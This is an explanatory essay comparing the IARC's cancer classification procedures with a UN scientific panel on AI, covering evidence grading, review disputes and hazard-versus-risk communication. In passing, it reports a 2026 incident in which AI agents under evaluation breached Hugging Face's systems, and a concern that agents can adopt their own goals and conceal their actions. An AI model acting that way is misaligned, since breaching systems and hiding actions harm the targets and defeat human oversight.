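# How an international AI risk assessment body can stay credible under industry and state pressure

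## What is IARC, and why compare an AI assessment body with it?

An international risk assessment body is a group of experts whom governments ask to assess the evidence about a danger, while the governments decide what to do about it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), has worked this way since the early 1970s. It convenes scientists to judge whether chemicals, infections, medicines or kinds of work can cause cancer, and companies and governments that stood to lose from its findings have fought a number of them. In August 2025 the United Nations created a panel of 40 experts to assess artificial intelligence, which published its first report in July 2026. Like IARC, the panel depends on the trust of people who may dislike what it finds, so IARC's long history of disputes offers evidence about which rules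 protect such a body.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

In everyday speech, "risk" covers ideas that assessment bodies keep apart. A hazard is the capacity of something to cause harm under some circumstances. Exposure is how much, how often and in what conditions people meet the hazard. Risk is the probability and severity of harm at a given exposure. EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from a European food information council, illustrates the difference with a pedestrian. Cars are a hazard to anyone who crosses a road, but the risk of an accident is high on a highway and low on a country road because the pedestrian meets many more cars on the highway. How often people cross also matters, so someone who crosses the country road ten times a day runs a higher risk than someone who crosses it once a month.

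Two experts can therefore give answers that sound opposed without disagreeing. One might say that cars kill pedestrians, and the other that a particular crossing is safe enough. IARC gives answers of the first kind. In its Preamble, the published rules for its reviews, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. Both IARC and one of its critics, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a US group that litigates for free-market causes, call the distinction "fundamental", and the Foundation adds that people often misunderstand it. IARC may have contributed to the confusion by using the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in the title of its review series until 2019, when it changed the phrase to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

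### IARC and its monographs

WHO's member states established IARC through the World Health Assembly in May 1965, after a French initiative. IARC lists West Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States as its founding members, and France provided the headquarters in Lyon. Participating states still run the agency. According to IARC's *Governance* page, a Governing Council of their representatives and the WHO Director-General sets general policy and elects the Director, who may serve at most two five-year terms. A separate Scientific Council reviews the research programme. The states nominate its members, who serve as experts rather than as representatives of their countries.

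IARC's participating states also fund it through assessed contributions. Its *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026), the record of a Governing Council session in May, list 30 participating states, including China, Russia and the United States. Iran had by then given notice of its withdrawal, which took effect on 20 August. The states split 70% of the assessed contributions equally and divide the other 30% by economic capacity. With 30 members, each state pays about 2.3% of the total as its equal share, and richer states pay a supplement on top of that.

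IARC also runs research and training, but its most contested product is the monograph, a review that classifies an agent by the strength of the evidence that it can cause cancer. An agent can be a chemical, a virus or a circumstance such as working as a painter. The series began in response to frequent requests, starting soon after 1965, for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. An advisory committee proposed a compendium in 1970, and the Governing Council agreed the next year. For each volume, a Working Group of outside experts weighs studies of people, laboratory animals and biological mechanisms, and places each agent in one of four classes, from carcinogenic (Group 1) to not classifiable (Group 3).

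IARC has no legal power, and its monographs do not recommend laws or policies, because the agency holds that governments must weigh local conditions and national priorities for themselves. A government may respond to a Group 1 classification with a ban, an exposure limit or no measure at all. IARC does, however, include in its Preamble the view that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment, and authorities around the world use the monographs for this. Its findings are attacked because they have considerable practical influence.

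### The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025, sets the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). It provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Assembly asked the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and for thematic briefs whenever the Panel finds them necessary. The Panel's work covers both the opportunities and the risks of AI but excludes military uses, such as weapons. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest and update the disclosure after appointment.

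More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

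The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out on 1 July, 120 days after that meeting and in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum that opened in Geneva on 6 July. In it, the Panel describes its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, which is looser than assigning each agent a single class, as IARC does. The report covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel's first thematic brief, on a security breach by AI agents, followed on 21 September. The second came in late November. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), published on the eve of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, reported its main finding that countries can benefit from AI without building the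 most advanced models themselves. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The other AI body, which Yoshua Bengio also chairs, has a narrower subject. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. According to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the edition of 3 February 2026 has 220 pages, more than 100 authors and the backing of an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries.

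### What "credible" means

People who say a scientific body has lost credibility may mean any of several failures, which David Cash and colleagues distinguished in 2003. They use "credibility" in a strict scientific sense, to mean that readers find the evidence and reasoning sound. Relevance, which they call salience, means that an assessment answers a question decision-makers actually face, in time for them to use it. Legitimacy means that the people affected believe the process was fair and respected their interests. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of how WHO designs its expert committees, uses the same scheme, with "quality" in place of credibility, and treats the three as the key determinants of whether scientific advice is effective.

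A body can do well on one of these and fail on another. A flawless study of an AI model that its developer withdrew two years ago has little relevance. Other governments will be suspicious of a sound and timely report if its authors all come from two rich countries. Opponents often attack a body's legitimacy because this requires no scientific argument. The United States objected to the UN Panel before the Panel had published any science. The US representative complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

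Gaining one of the three can also weaken another, as the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's press release for the brief, is dated 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Leaders could read an assessment of the incident within months, so the gain in relevance was large.

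Publishing the brief quickly meant less scrutiny. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that thematic briefs undergo less scientific review than the annual reports. (The "unedited" label alone would not show this, since UN offices commonly put it on texts that still await editing and translation.) The bodies that assess climate change and biodiversity review their drafts for far longer, and their cycles take six to seven years and three years respectively. On a three-year cycle, a study of the 2026 breach would appear in mid-2029, after the present members' terms have ended and probably long after OpenAI has replaced the agents in question. Publishing quickly was a reasonable choice, but if the brief turns out to contain a serious error, a company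 that dislikes a later report will be able to cite that error against it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a different trade-off. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives the summaries legitimacy because governments find it hard to disown them afterwards. But the process is slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. It also lets governments bargain over wording, which puts scientific credibility at some risk. The UN Panel's findings do not need such approval.

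### Why IARC is a useful comparison

Among the many scientific bodies that advise governments, IARC resembles an AI assessment body in the pressures it faces, beginning with commercial pressure. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to the "corrosive downstream impacts on regulation and litigation" of IARC's classifications. Whether or not those impacts are corrosive, the complaint is evidence that a classification can be expensive for whoever makes or sells the agent. At the Governing Council's session in May 2026, Brazil's delegate argued that IARC needed financial independence to withstand commercial pressures and offered about €100,000 towards it, according to IARC's published minutes. The UN Panel already publishes findings that could be expensive for companies. Its September brief names OpenAI in the title and raises the concern that current training methods, which are not unique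 to one company, can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

Manufacturers often know more about their products than any outsider does, and IARC has no power to make them share what they know. It publishes a call for data about a year before each Working Group meets. It may also invite specialists with a conflict of interest to contribute their knowledge, but it bars them from the evaluation itself. The UN Panel is in a weaker position. The General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research, much of which comes from industry, and gave it no right to demand a company's test results or incident records. The breach of Hugging Face began inside an evaluation at OpenAI, so OpenAI presumably has the fullest record of the agents' behaviour. Oweke counts four of the Panel's 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology firm.

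Governments may also turn against both bodies. The United States helped found IARC, and in May 2026 it took a seat on the agency's new budget committee. At the same session, the staff association described growing distress among employees, due partly to the agency's finances and to a possible American withdrawal. IARC's *Built Together, Sustained Together*, a message to its participating states from the same month, presents the agency's independence as a "collective asset" at a time of growing pressure on multilateral institutions. The American representative said of the UN Panel, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." The Panel has no authority over AI, but IARC has faced opposition even though it has no authority over chemicals.

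The comparison could fail at several points. A chemical remains the same substance for decades, whereas a developer can replace an AI model within months, so a classification might be out of date before anyone acts on it. Cancer researchers can count cases among people with years of exposure, but nobody has such a record for severe loss of human control over AI, and the Panel's own brief does not go as far as predicting it. Exposure is also less fixed, because a developer can add safeguards that limit what a system will do, or release its weights (the parameters that let anyone run it) and be unable to recall them. IARC assesses only whether an agent can cause cancer and leaves its benefits to others, while the UN Panel must assess benefits too. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the November brief, mentions documented gains from AI in health and agriculture. IARC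 recruits a new Working Group for every volume, while the Panel keeps the same 40 people for three years. Finally, IARC has had assessed contributions from its member states, whereas the Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may decide in a review planned for 2027 whether the Panel continues.

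## How does IARC turn evidence into a classification?

At IARC, experts grade the evidence from human studies, animal studies and biological mechanisms, and a published table then converts the three grades into a classification. The table leaves little room for argument, so a critic who rejects a classification usually has to dispute which studies the experts considered or how they graded the evidence.

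### From nomination to finished volume

Anyone may nominate an agent for review. About every five years, IARC convenes an Advisory Group of outside scientists to rank the nominations. The latest group met in Lyon for four days in March 2024. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group had 28 members from 22 countries and considered more than 200 candidates. The members asked whether people are currently exposed to the agent, and whether there is enough evidence to support a first classification or change an existing one. They gave high priority to electronic cigarettes and ultra-processed food. They gave no priority to microplastics because they thought the existing evidence would not support a classification.

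A high-priority rating does not guarantee a review. The high-priority list has about 120 entries, and IARC holds about three evaluation meetings a year. To finish the list in five years, it would have to cover about eight entries per meeting, but some meetings cover only one. The Advisory Group noted that IARC had evaluated no pesticides since 2015 and no infectious agents since 2012, and that 19 high-priority recommendations for pesticides and ten for infectious agents had accumulated.

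IARC's Director therefore has real discretion over which agents IARC evaluates. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) gives WHO three weeks to comment on the agents the Director proposes. The SOP is an updated agreement with WHO that went to the Governing Council in May. WHO may ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO has recently assessed the risk itself or is about to, but the Director has the final say. The Director may also choose an agent that is not on the priority list when a new hazard seems urgent.

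About a year before the meeting, IARC announces the agents and issues a call for data and a call for experts. The call for experts closes after about four months. The call for data stays open until a month before the meeting, so outsiders have about eleven months to point IARC to studies. Meanwhile, IARC's staff search databases such as PubMed, using search terms they design with a librarian. They discard irrelevant papers by title and abstract, under criteria fixed in advance. The Working Group, whose members IARC screens for conflicts of interest, checks this work, reads the remaining papers in full and records why it excludes any.

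Members then draft summaries of the studies before they travel to Lyon. At least two colleagues who did not work on a draft generally review it. Members may have published research on the agent themselves, so someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary.

The meeting lasts about eight days. DeBono's *Worker-Informed Science and the IARC Monographs* describes how 25 members from eight countries reviewed hundreds of studies when IARC evaluated work as a firefighter in June 2022. Members first work in four subgroups, on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms. Each subgroup revises its drafts, and every subgroup except the one on exposure proposes a grade for its evidence. The whole Working Group then meets in plenary session, where it can change the text and the grades before adopting them. The chair proposes an overall classification, and the group decides.

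IARC publishes a short summary in a medical journal, currently *The Lancet Oncology*, about two and a half weeks after the meeting. It aims to publish the full volume within about nine months of the meeting. The whole process takes around 21 months from the announcement, plus any years the agent spent on the priority list.

### The three streams of evidence

Most human studies of cancer are observational. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, so they compare cancer rates among people with different levels of exposure. A higher rate among the more exposed might be due to chance, bias (a flaw in how the researchers chose or measured people), or confounding, in which something else that accompanies the exposure causes the cancer. For example, workers who handle a solvent may also smoke more than other people.

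IARC defines the grades for human evidence by how well the studies deal with these alternatives:

- Sufficient: the studies show a positive association, and the Working Group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- Limited: a causal explanation is credible, but the group cannot rule out the alternatives.
- Inadequate: the studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way, or no studies exist.
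- Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity: several high-quality studies, covering the full range of human exposure, consistently find no association.

Animal evidence receives the same four grades, but the criteria differ. It is normally "sufficient" if the agent increases malignant tumours, or a suitable mix of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if it finds the increase in both sexes. Evidence is "limited" if it comes from a single experiment that doesn't meet this standard, or if it shows only benign tumours.

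Working Groups grade mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent might cause cancer, as strong, limited or inadequate. They organise much of it around ten "key characteristics" that known human carcinogens often share, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Strong evidence means that results agree across several experimental systems, and the group must specify whether the evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from other experimental systems. The group may also find strong evidence that an agent belongs to a class that includes a known or probable carcinogen, or that it causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in humans.

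These definitions leave a lot to judgement. Two competent epidemiologists might disagree on whether a study has dealt with smoking well enough for "reasonable confidence", and their disagreement could move an agent into or out of Group 1. The American Chemistry Council, a US industry association, has pressed IARC to adopt a formal scheme for rating studies. The advisers who revised the rules in 2018 rejected standardised checklists and formulas. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) argues that observational studies differ too much for a checklist to capture their strengths and flaws, and that Working Groups should instead explain their judgements. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend more on who is in the Working Group.

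### How the grades combine

The current table dates from the 2019 revision of the Preamble. By its own count, IARC had by then updated the Preamble ten times since 1977. Before the revision, Working Groups usually combined the human and animal evidence first, then used mechanistic evidence to move the result up or down. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), who were advisers on the revision or IARC staff, explain in *The IARC Monographs* that groups now weigh all three in one step because human and animal studies cover only a fraction of the agents people are exposed to, while mechanistic studies have become more plentiful and more useful.

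A compact version of the table follows. "Any" means the grade does not affect the result, and "below sufficient" covers every lower grade.

| Human studies | Animal studies | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in human cells or experimental systems; limited; or inadequate | 2A |
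| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Below sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong: agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Below sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems; limited; or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Below sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2B |
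| Limited | Sufficient | Strong: animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

In an imaginary case, factory workers who use an industrial solvent have more bladder cancer than other workers, but many of them smoke, and the studies cannot separate the effect of the solvent from that of smoking. The human evidence is therefore limited. Two independent experiments find malignant tumours in rats, which makes the animal evidence sufficient. A few laboratory tests suggest that the solvent damages DNA, but the range of tests is narrow, so the mechanistic evidence is limited. IARC would put the solvent in Group 2A, probably carcinogenic.

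Suppose only the human evidence changes. If a large new study still finds the excess after accounting for smoking, and the Working Group raises the grade to sufficient, the solvent moves to Group 1 regardless of the animal evidence. If better studies give conflicting results and the grade falls to inadequate, the solvent drops to 2B. It would also drop to 2B if the human evidence stayed the same but the group found a serious flaw in one of the rat experiments and lowered the animal grade to limited.

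The effect of new mechanistic evidence depends on where it comes from. Strong evidence of DNA damage in cells taken from human donors would leave the solvent in 2A. Strong evidence of the same damage in the exposed workers themselves would move it to Group 1, even if nobody had ruled out smoking as the cause of their cancers. If researchers showed that the rat tumours arise through a process that humans lack, the solvent would fall to 2B. It would fall to Group 3 only if both the human and animal evidence gave less support, for instance if the human evidence were inadequate and the animal evidence limited.

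As in this example, evidence generally counts for more the closer it comes to the people IARC wants to protect. *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity*, an analysis of IARC's method, treats this closeness as one of two principles behind the procedure. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* alleges that the key characteristics cannot tell carcinogens from harmless substances. IARC concedes part of this, warning that harmless substances can also cause oxidative stress, one of the ten characteristics. The table limits the effect of any such weakness, because an agent with strong evidence of key characteristics but no adequate support from human or animal studies reaches only 2B.

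A Working Group may depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why. Classifications made under the previous rules stay in force until IARC reviews the agents again, so two agents in 2A may have met different standards. Under those rules, a group could place an agent in 2A on limited human evidence alone, which would now lead to 2B.

The revision also abolished Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which had only ever held one of about 1,000 agents. The American Chemistry Council objects that IARC will now never clear an agent, however reassuring the evidence. IARC's advisers replied that it is nearly impossible to show that an agent is harmless to every susceptible population under every condition. A Working Group can still add a sentence to a Group 3 classification saying that scientists have studied the agent well and found no sign of carcinogenic activity. But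 the objection has some force, because a reader who sees only "Group 3" cannot tell such an agent from one that nobody has studied properly. Group 3 is also the largest group. In July 2026 it held 498 agents, compared with 135 in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B, according to ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026).

The groups don't measure potency, meaning how much cancer an agent causes at a given exposure. Suppose one agent raises a person's lifetime chance of a cancer from 1% to 20%, and another raises it from 1% to 1.1%. If large, careful studies establish both effects, both agents belong in Group 1. This is why plutonium, tobacco and processed meat are all in Group 1. A third agent might be more dangerous than either and remain in Group 2B because few people have been exposed to it and nobody has tracked their health. Working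 Groups do consider whether cancer rates rise with exposure, but they use the answer to judge whether the agent causes cancer at all. The words "probably" (2A) and "possibly" (2B) have no numerical meaning either. They indicate only that the evidence is stronger for a 2A agent than for a 2B agent.

### Why only public evidence counts

A Working Group generally considers only studies that journals have published or accepted. It may also use other final, publicly available documents, such as government reports and doctoral theses, if they contain enough detail for the group to judge the methods and results. IARC's Director explained in a briefing for the agency's councils (IARC, 2018) that the rule lets outsiders scrutinise the basis of a decision rather than rely on "appeals to authority or trust". The rule also keeps out preliminary findings that their authors may later change.

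Critics accuse IARC of cherry-picking because it leaves out studies that companies have not made public. IARC replies that it accepts industry-funded research if it is public and sufficiently detailed. But regulators often see studies that the public cannot, especially on pesticides and medicines, so a regulator and IARC may reach different conclusions about the same product without either making a mistake.

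Since its 2019 revision, IARC has invited regulators, and companies through those regulators, to make unpublished studies of regulated products such as pesticides and medicines public before the call for data closes. The Working Group may use such a study only if there is enough public information to assess its quality, its results and the possibility of selective reporting. The last condition matters because a company might run ten animal experiments and release only the three that found no tumours, which would mislead even if all three were flawless. IARC cannot compel anyone to release studies this way, however, so a damaging study can stay secret.

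### How a Working Group settles disagreement

Working Groups aim for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If agreement is not clear, the chair may poll the members to see how opinion is divided. If substantial differences of interpretation remain, the group's consensus still determines the classification, but the volume may describe the alternative views, the scientific reasons for them and roughly how much support each had.

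The Preamble allows a working group to publish a dissent or the result of a poll but does not require it. The 2026 procedure with WHO is firmer about the short journal summary, which is to present "any significant minority expert judgment" alongside the main evidence. In 2018, the American Chemistry Council asked for compulsory polls wherever consensus failed, published results, and a two-thirds majority for any Group 1 classification. IARC adopted none of this. A voting threshold would have been awkward in any case, because members who agreed that the human evidence was sufficient could still block the classification that the table assigns to it. Publishing the polls would be easier to justify, because readers would learn whether one member or nearly half the members opposed placing an agent in Group 2A.

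### The dispute over outside review

IARC invites the public to nominate agents, submit studies and report undeclared conflicts of interest, but before releasing a monograph it neither seeks public comment on the draft nor sends it to independent reviewers. In its 2018 submission to IARC's advisers, the American Chemistry Council asked for both, and wanted the Director to ensure that each monograph responded fully to the comments. After the revision left the practice unchanged, the Council objected that IARC relies mainly on peer-reviewed research but does not submit its own conclusions to peer review. Schachtman (2026) repeats the complaint in *IARC's Precautionary Science*, a critique for the Washington Legal Foundation, and argues that secret deliberation encourages groupthink.

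IARC's advisers replied that the procedure already contains several rounds of peer review. Colleagues check each draft before the meeting, a subgroup then goes through it, and specialists from other fields examine it in plenary. The advisers called this "more rigorous than the peer review of a typical journal manuscript". They are probably right about the handling of individual studies, since a journal typically asks two or three people to read a paper in their spare time, whereas a Working Group spends eight days on the evidence. But these reviewers all belong to the group that IARC selected and share responsibility for its result, so they are less likely to notice an assumption they all share than to catch a misread table.

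IARC has given two reasons for keeping drafts confidential. Its Preamble says that early papers would give a misleading impression of the consensus that emerged after a week of discussion. In the 2018 briefing, the Director added that confidentiality protects the scientists from interference by vested interests. The Director also noted that the US National Research Council keeps its drafts and review comments confidential. The comparison only partly supports IARC because, as the American Chemistry Council points out, the National Research Council's reports go through expert review. A body can therefore keep its drafts private and still have outsiders check them.

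Other agencies disclose more than IARC does. The European Food Safety Authority told Reuters that anyone can trace its assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate "from start to finish", including its response to public comments. The US Environmental Protection Agency published a 1,261-page transcript of a three-day panel meeting on the same chemical, according to the Reuters story, which Canadian Cattlemen reprinted as *In glyphosate review, WHO cancer agency edited out 'non-carcinogenic' findings*. IARC publishes no comparable record. It admits observers to its meetings, some from industry, and according to the Director's briefing, all participants can see the drafts and follow the discussions. A manufacturer with an observer at the meeting may therefore know more about how IARC reached a classification than the doctors and workers who rely on it.

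Public comment before release would give companies time to lobby against a result they already knew, and would delay an already slow process. Confidential review by a few outside scientists would carry much less of that risk. IARC could also publish its drafts and the reviewers' comments with the finished volume, when it would be too late to influence the classification, although critics could still quote an abandoned draft as if it were a suppressed finding.

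## Should an assessment body judge hazard alone?

IARC groups agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much they raise a person's risk. When IARC evaluated processed meat in 2015, it published its hazard finding alone and left risk assessment to governments. When it evaluated the sweetener aspartame in 2023, a second committee assessed the risk, and the two published their results on the same day. Comparing the responses to these evaluations helps show whether a hazard finding should be published alone.

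### Processed meat and tobacco

In October 2015, a Working Group of 22 experts from ten countries placed processed meat in Group 1, carcinogenic to humans, because it found sufficient evidence that eating it causes colorectal cancer. Processed meat is salted, cured, fermented or smoked meat, such as bacon, ham and hot dogs. The group placed red meat, which includes unprocessed beef, pork and lamb, in Group 2A. In its press release, IARC (2015) reported that each 50 g portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%.

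The 18% is a relative increase, and the release gave no baseline. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who eat no processed meat develop colorectal cancer during their lives, which is close to the overall rate in many rich countries. If 1,000 similar people ate 50 g a day, roughly one hot dog, and the 18% applied throughout their lives, 59 would develop it. Their lifetime risk would rise from 5% to 5.9%, or nine extra cases per 1,000 people. *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption* (Zec, Minto and colleagues, 2019) gives a confidence interval of 10% to 28% for the estimate, which would mean between five and 14 extra cases.

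A person who likes bacon might reasonably accept an increase of this size. A health ministry would find it harder to ignore, because ten million people eating 50 g a day would have about 90,000 extra cases over their lifetimes. Kurt Straif, who then ran the monographs programme, said in the release that the risk to an individual "remains small", but that the effect on public health is important because so many people eat processed meat.

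The Telegraph told its readers that processed meat "ranks alongside smoking as major cause of cancer", mistaking a ranking of evidence for a ranking of danger. Group 1 also contains tobacco, asbestos and plutonium. The mistake is easy to make, because numbered groups look like a ranking of danger and journalists tend to explain an unfamiliar group by naming its most famous members. The BBC also named plutonium and alcohol, but added that a bacon sandwich is not as bad as smoking.

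Comparing an agent with others in its hazard group can mislead people in either direction. After IARC placed the radiation from mobile phones in Group 2B in 2011, phones sounded dangerous in newspapers that listed them with DDT and exhaust fumes, and harmless in those that listed them with coffee and talcum powder, according to Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics. Ingredients Network reports that the sweetener makers' trade association later used the same kind of comparison to reassure people, pointing out that aspartame shared its group with kimchi.

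IARC contributed to the confusion in 2015. Its press release did not explain that the groups grade evidence, and left such matters to separate question-and-answer documents. Within days, a spokesman named Härtl told the press that having tobacco, processed meat and arsenic in one group was a "shortcoming" of the system.

Tobacco is far more harmful than processed meat, but relative risks alone do not measure the gap well. Zec and colleagues contrast the relative risk of 1.18 for processed meat with one of 45.6 for men who smoke, for one type of lung cancer. If one in 1,000 men who have never smoked developed this cancer, about 46 in 1,000 smokers would. Those 45 extra cases are five times the nine in the meat example. The relative risks suggest a much wider gap because they do not reflect how rare this cancer is among non-smokers. Smoking also causes many other cancers and heart disease,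 so its total harm is far greater than this comparison implies. To compare two hazards, a regulator therefore needs the baseline rate of each disease as well as the relative increase.

Zec and colleagues also worried that an exaggerated message could itself do harm. They simulated ten European countries and estimated that if the number of heavy eaters of processed meat fell by 1%, there would be about 406 fewer colorectal cancers a year, with an interval from 244 more to 1,057 fewer. If falling sales destroyed 0.1% of the industry's jobs, about 27 people would die over four years from losing their work. But the researchers had to assume the job losses, and they took the 0.1% from a study of tobacco taxes in China. Their simulation makes harm from a food scare plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone lost a job because of the 2015 announcement.

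The announcement did not change official advice much either. EUFIC's *Red and processed meats and the risks of cancer* notes that dietary guidelines already recommended eating less of both kinds of meat. Christopher Wild, then IARC's Director, said the findings supported that advice, and that governments would have to weigh red meat's nutritional value against the risk.

### Aspartame and the daily limit

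Aspartame has sweetened diet drinks, chewing gum and yoghurt since the 1980s. IARC had not evaluated it before 2023, but the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), had done so twice. JECFA considers every kind of harm an additive might cause and estimates how likely the harm is at the amounts people consume. It expresses the result as an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. To set this intake, such committees usually divide the highest dose that caused no harm in animals by a safety factor, often 100.

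According to IARC's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023), an IARC Working Group of 25 experts met in Lyon from 6 to 13 June, and JECFA met from 27 June to 6 July. The two bodies announced their conclusions together on 14 July in IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC had found limited evidence that aspartame causes a type of liver cancer in humans, and limited evidence from animal and mechanistic studies. IARC's classification table places this combination in Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic. JECFA found insufficient reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight.

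For an adult who weighs 70 kg, the limit is 70 × 40 = 2,800 mg a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, so the adult would reach the limit at about 9 to 14 cans, assuming no aspartame from other food. A child who weighs 20 kg has a limit of 800 mg and would reach it at about three or four cans. The hazard classification is the same for both, although each can uses up a much larger share of the child's limit.

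The two conclusions sounded opposed but were compatible. In IARC's scheme, "limited" human evidence means that other explanations remain possible, and JECFA found the evidence of a link in humans "not convincing". A scientist could accept both and also think that people who stay within the limit have little reason to worry while researchers run better studies.

Governments had pressed for this coordination, and some had wanted more. In letters that the US Food and Drug Administration published as *FDA's Letter Exchange Involving Aspartame*, the United States objected to WHO's plan for overlapping reviews and argued that JECFA was better suited because it considers all toxic effects, including cancer. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the US health department warned that parallel reviews could "seriously undermine" confidence in the scientific process. In March 2023, Japan's health ministry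 asked WHO only to coordinate the reviews and release the conclusions on the same day, according to Reuters' *Aspartame to be declared a possible carcinogen by WHO's cancer research agency*.

WHO did what Japan had suggested. IARC still did its own evaluation, which it later described as part of a "highly coordinated effort" within WHO, and JECFA could take the cancer finding into account. Ireland's food safety authority, FSAI, said the order of the meetings and the cooperation between the two secretariats had made a comprehensive evaluation possible.

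### Did the joint release reduce confusion?

A leak makes it possible to compare coverage of the hazard finding alone with coverage of both findings. Reuters published its story about Japan's letter in late June, while JECFA was still deliberating, and the headline gave only IARC's conclusion. Two weeks later, Reuters' *WHO cancer arm deems aspartame "possible carcinogen"; consumption limits unchanged* (2023) gave both conclusions in its headline and opened by saying that aspartame remained safe at levels already agreed. The agency, the agent and the classification were the same, so the extra information from JECFA probably explains most of the difference.

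Other outlets followed the same pattern on release. CNN's headline paired the possible link to cancer with the unchanged intake guidelines. *WHO Classifies Sweetener Aspartame As Possible Carcinogen; FDA Disagrees*, a KFF Health News roundup of US coverage, found outlets stressing that the risk appeared very low. These headlines were much calmer than those about meat in 2015, but the contrast is weaker evidence for joint release than it seems. Aspartame was only a "possible" carcinogen, so journalists might have written calmer headlines anyway. IARC had also improved its wording. Unlike the 2015 release, the 2023 release explained that the groups reflect the strength of evidence rather than the risk at a given exposure.

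Even so, much confusion remained after the joint release. At a press conference, WHO's head of nutrition had to help consumers make sense of what Nation Thailand's *WHO cancer arm deems aspartame 'possible carcinogen,' consumption limits unchanged* called "seemingly conflicting declarations". PBS reported that the classification had caused concern and confusion about the risks. Later in July, the Irish Times opinion piece *Aspartame is not, repeat not, a dangerous carcinogen* (2023) blamed media reports for "fear and confusion". Nearly three years later, The Week's *FACT CHECK* (2026) was still correcting viral posts that linked Diet Coke to cancer.

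The joint release therefore seems to have improved the news reports, but its effect on what people believe is unknown because nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after it. The leak also exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Dozens of people knew IARC's conclusion for a month before publication, and for the last two weeks of that month the public had the hazard finding without the daily limit. During those two weeks, an industry statement on PR Newswire warned that the leaked opinion could push consumers towards sugar. Holding the two meetings closer together would leave less time for leaks and for industry to respond to them.

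### How the public reads the groups

Research suggests that explaining the difference between hazard and risk has only a limited effect on readers. In *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020) gave each of three groups a different version of IARC's press release on mobile phones: the original, one with added text presenting it as a risk assessment, and one with added text presenting it as a hazard identification. Fewer people in the third group mistook the release for a risk assessment, but the three groups did not differ in how risky they thought phones were.

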